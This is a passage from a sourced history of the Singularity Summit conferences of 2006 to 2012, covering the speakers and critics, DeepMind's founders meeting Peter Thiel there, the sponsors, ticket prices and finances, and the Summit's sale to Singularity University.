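AI researchers and forecasters gave most of the talks in 2007. They included Peter Norvig of Google, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the forecaster Paul Saffo. In 2008 more of the speakers were entrepreneurs or came from companies, including speakers from Intel and IBM, Peter Diamandis on innovation prizes and Esther Dyson on personal genomics. The 2009 programme was the largest and most varied, with talks ranging from quantum computing to the economics of cognitive ability.

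Vassar had announced a shift to biology for 2010, and about half of that year's talks concerned brains, bodies or cells, including Ellen Heber-Katz's on mice that regenerate tissue and Lance Becker's on the boundary between life and death. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen and the financial writer John Mauldin spoke about growth and crisis, and the media figures included Ken Jennings and the television presenter Jason Silva. Psychology was prominent in 2012, with Steven Pinker on violence, Temple Grandin on different ways of thinking and a question session with Kahneman. Linda Avey spoke on genomics that year, and John Wilbanks on health data.

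This probably explains much of the fall in the loose count, since a specialist in tissue regeneration has no particular reason to discuss how an intelligence explosion would unfold. The host institute's staff gave a growing share of the talks on that subject. Yudkowsky gave two of the ten talks counted for 2006 and 2007, and institute staff gave three of the six counted for later years.

Some listeners thought the talks were too varied. After the first day in 2009, a blogger for The New Atlantis complained that the talks were dry and too short for their technical detail. To the blogger, many speakers seemed to have taken a talk from elsewhere and added a few remarks about the Singularity at the beginning and end. The blogger skipped the opening talks on the second morning as "pretty peripheral to the Singularity".

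Pinker didn't mention the Singularity in his 2012 talk. Four years earlier he had said there was "not the slightest reason to believe" in one. Kurzweil spoke next and used Pinker's figures on declining violence as further evidence for his view that health, wealth and happiness grow exponentially.

### Doubts and replies

The organisers invited critics, most of whom disputed Kurzweil's exponential curves. In 2007 Norvig pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that output figures leave out improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, not adjusted for inflation, while a far more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later.

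The science journalist John Horgan made a similar case in 2008, citing slow progress in nuclear fusion, gene therapy, infectious disease, mental illness and the "war on cancer". He also accused believers of using language better suited to religion than to science, at a time when science needed public support. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology grows exponentially, but said that medicine would start to do so as it became an information science. His reply answers Horgan's examples only if medicine does change in that way, which was the point in dispute.

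Ariel Rabkin, a computer science doctoral student at Berkeley who did not attend in 2009, told Myers that human-level AI was "really hard" and that no colleague had ever mentioned the Singularity. Glenn Derene of *Popular Mechanics*, also in Ross's collection, thought the speakers underestimated the difficulty. Still, he promised that if a computer began to improve its own intelligence, he would unplug it and attack it with a baseball bat.

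At the party on Saturday night, Hamdan Azhar, who wrote the Mic report, asked Kurzweil how anyone can know that today's good trends will continue after the Singularity if it is a break in history. The strong claims of accelerating change and the event horizon conflict on this point. Kurzweil said the trends would continue and, when asked, confirmed that this was a prediction.

### The speakers who went on to build AI

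Several speakers later became important in AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who both spoke in 2010, founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke in 2011 and 2012, invested in DeepMind. Chris Olah appeared in 2012 as one of the Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel paid to pursue projects outside university. Fortune's *Peter Thiel*, a page of news headlines, calls him an Anthropic cofounder.

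Hassabis's talk was about how to build AGI. He said researchers had tried two approaches. Some wrote down rules for thinking, which hadn't worked, and others copied the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying Microsoft Excel by taking a computer apart and watching its transistors. He proposed copying the brain's methods instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to extract general principles. In an interview before the event, The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, he said one missing piece was a learning algorithm that could get from what a machine perceives to an abstract idea such as a city.

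According to Hodson, the talk was partly a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Thiel. His opening slide showed the DeepMind logo. This was the company's first public appearance, three months before it was officially founded.

According to the 2026 essay *Book Review*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg already knew the Singularity scene. He brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relies on *The New York Times*, places the decisive conversation at a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked about how the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both have the same value. The accounts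 are compatible if the Summit led to the party.

Yudkowsky had spent years warning about the wrong kind of AI, but he helped DeepMind, one of the first companies that set out to build AGI, find its main early investor. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Tallinn joined only in the second and third rounds, and the fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, according to a correction quoted in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014.

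## Sponsors, ticket prices and the sale to Singularity University

Thiel was helping to pay for the Summit long before Hassabis used it to meet him. His hedge fund, Clarium Capital, co-sponsored the first one, and in 2007 he gave the institute $125,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of the institute's tax filings. In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky (2011), who was assessing it for the charity evaluator GiveWell, that it had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Because the institute got a third or more of its income from him, it had good reason to want a conference that covered its own costs and brought in other supporters.

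### The backers

The 2006 press release that Yudkowsky forwarded lists four co-sponsors besides the institute and Clarium. They were Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the San Francisco design studio MINE, and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student group that two freshmen had started in 2004.

The only long list is from 2008. The release reprinted in *Singularity Summit 2008* names fifteen partners:

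- **Companies and investors:** Clarium Capital, Cartmell Holdings, DFJ, SciVestor, Twine, Powerset, Novamente, United Therapeutics and MINE
- **Publications and websites:** KurzweilAI.net, IEEE Spectrum and Robotics Trends
- **Non-profits:** the X PRIZE Foundation, the Long Now Foundation and the Foresight Nanotech Institute

Ten of these fifteen sponsors had a personal connection to the event. Thiel, Kurzweil, Nova Spivack of Twine, Ben Goertzel of Novamente, Peter Diamandis of X PRIZE and Glenn Zorpette of IEEE Spectrum were all listed as speakers that year. DFJ, Powerset and Foresight had each supplied a speaker in an earlier year. Brian Cartmell, presumably the owner of Cartmell Holdings, had given the institute $75,000 in 2007. The list therefore mostly shows whom the organisers already knew, and is weak evidence of what an outside company would have thought it was sponsoring.

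The release doesn't list what each partner contributed. Some may have given only publicity, as Long Now and Foresight did by posting notices of the 2008 Summit on their sites. Apart from the institute, no backer in either year worked mainly on making AI safe.

The record for the other years is poor. The 2007 announcement from Emerson names no sponsors. The Singularity Institute's printout of the 2009 site shows a "Partners" page in the menu, but the lead partner's name was probably in a logo that the printout lacks. No partner list for 2010, 2011 or 2012 has come to light. There was some sponsorship money, since *SIAI* mentions it as a source of revenue. But the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) still included the aim to "gain corporate sponsors", so large companies were probably not paying much by then.

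### Prices, costs and attendance

In the table, "comment" marks figures from readers' comments on Yudkowsky's blog post *Singularity Summit 2008*, and "filing" marks figures from the institute's tax returns.

| Year | Ticket | Known costs and income | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Free | Cost about $110,000 (comment) | No figure found |
| 2007 | $50 | Cost $101,577 (filing); tickets raised about $50,000 (comment) | About 600 or about 1,000 |
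| 2008 | Paid, but price not found | Donors to add $2 for every $1 of registrations (comment) | No figure found |
| 2009 | $498 | No figure found | More than 800 |
| 2010 | $485, $585 or $685 | Income of $158,891 (filing) | No figure found; 1,100 seats |
| 2011 | Price not found | Income of $282,134 (filing) | No figure found |
| 2012 | Price not found | Income of $295,086 (filing) | No figure found |

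The commenter who gave the cost of the 2006 Summit wrote that the institute and the sponsors had paid all of it, and that the 2007 Summit "undoubtedly cost more". The filing suggests that the 2007 Summit cost slightly less, but the filing would leave out anything a sponsor paid for directly, so the commenter may be right.

The $50 ticket for 2007 included a reserved seat for both days, two lunches and a reception. Emerson said such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars, but the organisers had kept the price low to bring in many people and "raise awareness and understanding of an important 21st century issue". *SIAI* wrongly states that the Summit was free until 2008. Its source is Yudkowsky's post, which warned that registration "costs actual money this year", implying that it had been free the year before.

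Bailey estimated the 2007 audience at about 600, while Omohundro (2007), a speaker and an adviser to the institute, put it at about 1,000, including over 40 media outlets. The reported ticket income of $50,000 favours the higher number, since 1,000 tickets at $50 each would raise that amount and 600 would raise only $30,000. But the $50,000 is a round number from a comment. Both estimates could also be right if about 1,000 people bought tickets and Bailey saw 600 of them in the hall at one time.

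The organisers' aim changed in 2008. Yudkowsky wrote that past Summits had been "media successes" but not "fundraising successes", so Emerson and others were "trying it a little differently". One commenter wrote that Thiel and Cartmell would match every ticket purchase two to one, so each dollar spent on a ticket would bring the institute three. Another corrected the list of donors, which included Thiel and others but not Cartmell at that point.

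Myers reported that by 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, which was ten times the price two years earlier. Two hedge fund managers told Myers they had flown in from London for the summit because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments.

McCabe's 2010 notice on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog lists all the ticket prices for that year. A ticket cost $485 until 1 July, $585 until the end of that month and $685 from August. Students got $100 off, and anyone who referred friends who paid full price got another $100 off for each one, so a student who referred four could attend free at the lowest price. The notice also links to singularitysummit.com, which confirms the site's address in 2010.

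McCabe also described the ticket as a tax-deductible donation, "almost all of which" would support the institute's research and academic work. That is hard to believe, because half a year later the staff described the Summit to Karnofsky as only "(slightly) revenue-positive", which means that nearly all the money it brought in was spent on running it.

Prices rose in the same years that the publicity moved away from AI risk. In 2007 the organisers priced the event to spread a message, but from 2009 they were selling a professional conference. Someone deciding whether to spend $500 may care more about famous speakers and useful contacts than about a warning. The organisers don't link the two changes in any of their documents, and Vassar replaced Emerson as leader at about the same time, so the price is at most part of the explanation.

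### Whether it made money

US charities report service income separately from donations on a yearly tax return, Form 990. According to *SIAI*, all of the institute's service income came from the Summit. The later figures in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* fit this, because service income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, the first year without a Summit. The amounts for 2011 and 2012 may include some fees from rationality courses the institute ran in those years.

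The 2010 income of $158,891 is surprisingly low. Even at the lowest full price, it would account for only about 330 tickets, and the room had 1,100 seats. Either many people got in free or at a discount, or the institute recorded some of the ticket money as donations, which would fit how McCabe described it.

The returns, as ProPublica summarises them, don't separate the Summit's costs from the institute's other spending, so the evidence for a profit comes from the staff. They told Karnofsky in February 2011 that the Summit made slightly more than it cost, and wrote in the August plan that it was "beginning to yield a profit". *SIAI* also reports a surplus for 2010, but its author did not yet have that year's return and had been talking to the staff, so this is probably the same claim. In the August plan, the staff also proposed getting lines of credit to cover the "recurring cash-flow pinches"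 from paying salaries and renting event spaces.

The institute may not have gained from a Summit that made a small profit on paper. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the executive director pointed out that some supporters had donated less, or nothing, because they had bought Summit tickets. If a tenth of the 2011 ticket money would otherwise have been donated, the institute lost about $28,000 in donations, which could easily exceed a small surplus.

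### What the institute got out of it

In the 2011 plan, the staff wrote that the Summit raised money, spread the institute's "core message" and occasionally drew leading researchers into work on problems related to AI. They counted Chalmers, Omohundro and James Miller among the speakers who later produced work relevant to the institute's mission. They also hoped to hold Summits abroad, for example in Australia, if these could make a profit.

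Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's arguments about AI, but told the staff that although many impressive people were loosely connected with them, for instance as Summit speakers, few explicitly endorsed the mission or the institute's ability to carry it out. The staff answered that some impressive people did endorse them, above all Thiel and Tallinn, both donors. Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had not found one. This was a reasonable answer, but only Thiel had spoken at a Summit by then.

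A survey of MIRI's donors also offers some evidence on whether a broad event drew strangers towards the narrower cause. In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across it, and about 35 replied. Twenty-one had found it through Yudkowsky's blog posts and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction, which leaves about ten for all other sources, including the Summit. MIRI concluded that it was very difficult to win donors among people who had not already spent a lot of time with ideas such as existential risk or effective altruism.

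This suggests that the Summit was not an effective way to find large donors, at least directly. The survey did not cover people who gave less, those who had stopped giving by 2013, or those who came to help with research instead. It also took place a year after the last Summit. Still, if the conference had been the institute's main source of new supporters, more than ten of these 35 donors should have mentioned it.

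### The sale

In late 2011, Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Summit, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). A few months earlier, the institute's plan had made the Summit one of its four priorities. Luke Muehlhauser replaced Vassar as head of the institute at around the time of the approach. The deal took a year to close, so the institute was probably still negotiating while it sold tickets for the 2012 Summit.

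On 6 December 2012, Singularity University announced its purchase of the Summit and the Singularity Institute brand, including the domain singularity.org. The institute kept its staff, research and mission but had to find a new name. It was to remain co-producer of the Summit "in some succeeding years".

The university planned a larger Summit built around its own courses. These covered AI and robotics, energy and the environment, biotechnology, medicine and neuroscience, computing and networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design. AI would therefore share one of eight tracks with robotics, and no track would cover the danger of AI. The university's chief executive, Rob Nail, described its mission as teaching leaders about the "disruptive implications and opportunities of accelerating technologies". This is the Singularity as understood by Kurzweil, who was the university's chancellor.

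In the announcement, Muehlhauser gave the tactful explanation that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute began to investigate "the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". The meaning had indeed broadened, partly because of the institute's own advertising for the Summit.

When he wrote to supporters, he put more emphasis on a change of strategy. In the Singularity Institute's December newsletter, he wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mostly on building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought there were enough potential researchers if the institute could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", which was not available for day-to-day expenses. By the spring of 2014, MIRI had three full-time researchers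 on Friendly AI.

The announcement doesn't give a price. ProPublica's figures from the institute's tax returns show no income from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, then $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013, but don't identify the assets. The 2012 amount very probably came from the university, since the institute had little else to sell. The 2013 amount could include a second instalment, but MIRI had also begun selling a large donation of cryptocurrency, which had brought in about $227,000 by March 2014. The price was therefore probably at least about $330,000, and could have been nearly $700,000.

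Even the lower figure is more than the Summit's whole income in 2012, a high price for a conference that made little profit. The university was presumably paying mostly for the name. The January newsletter described the Summit as "a key asset in the singularity brand space" and credited Vassar with the non-profit equivalent of "a successful exit", start-up founders' term for selling their company.

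### After the sale

MIRI chose its new name after market research. Researchers said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and they advised a general name because an organisation's work can change. In a 2013 discussion titled *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader was glad that the name no longer included "Singularity", which the reader said had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "all kinds of weird initial associations".

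MIRI's new website featured its research on the home page and put the archive of Summit talks in the "About" section. The announcement of the sale mentions only the domain singularity.org. The Summit's own domain, singularitysummit.com, probably went with the conference, but no document found confirms this.

The planned co-production seems never to have happened. MIRI's page on the Summit still describes it as an annual conference "co-produced by MIRI and Singularity University", but the list of talks ends in 2012. Amy Willey, who had organised the Summit since 2010, left the institute at the end of 2012, partly because of the sale. MIRI said in its review of 2013 that it had no plans to sell tickets to a new conference.

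The university later ran events called summits. The University of Toronto's *SingularityU summit another example of Toronto's emerging innovation hub status* describes the first one in Canada, a two-day meeting of "technology thinkers, entrepreneurs and futurists" with talks on the future of health, transport, and the balance between privacy and freedom.
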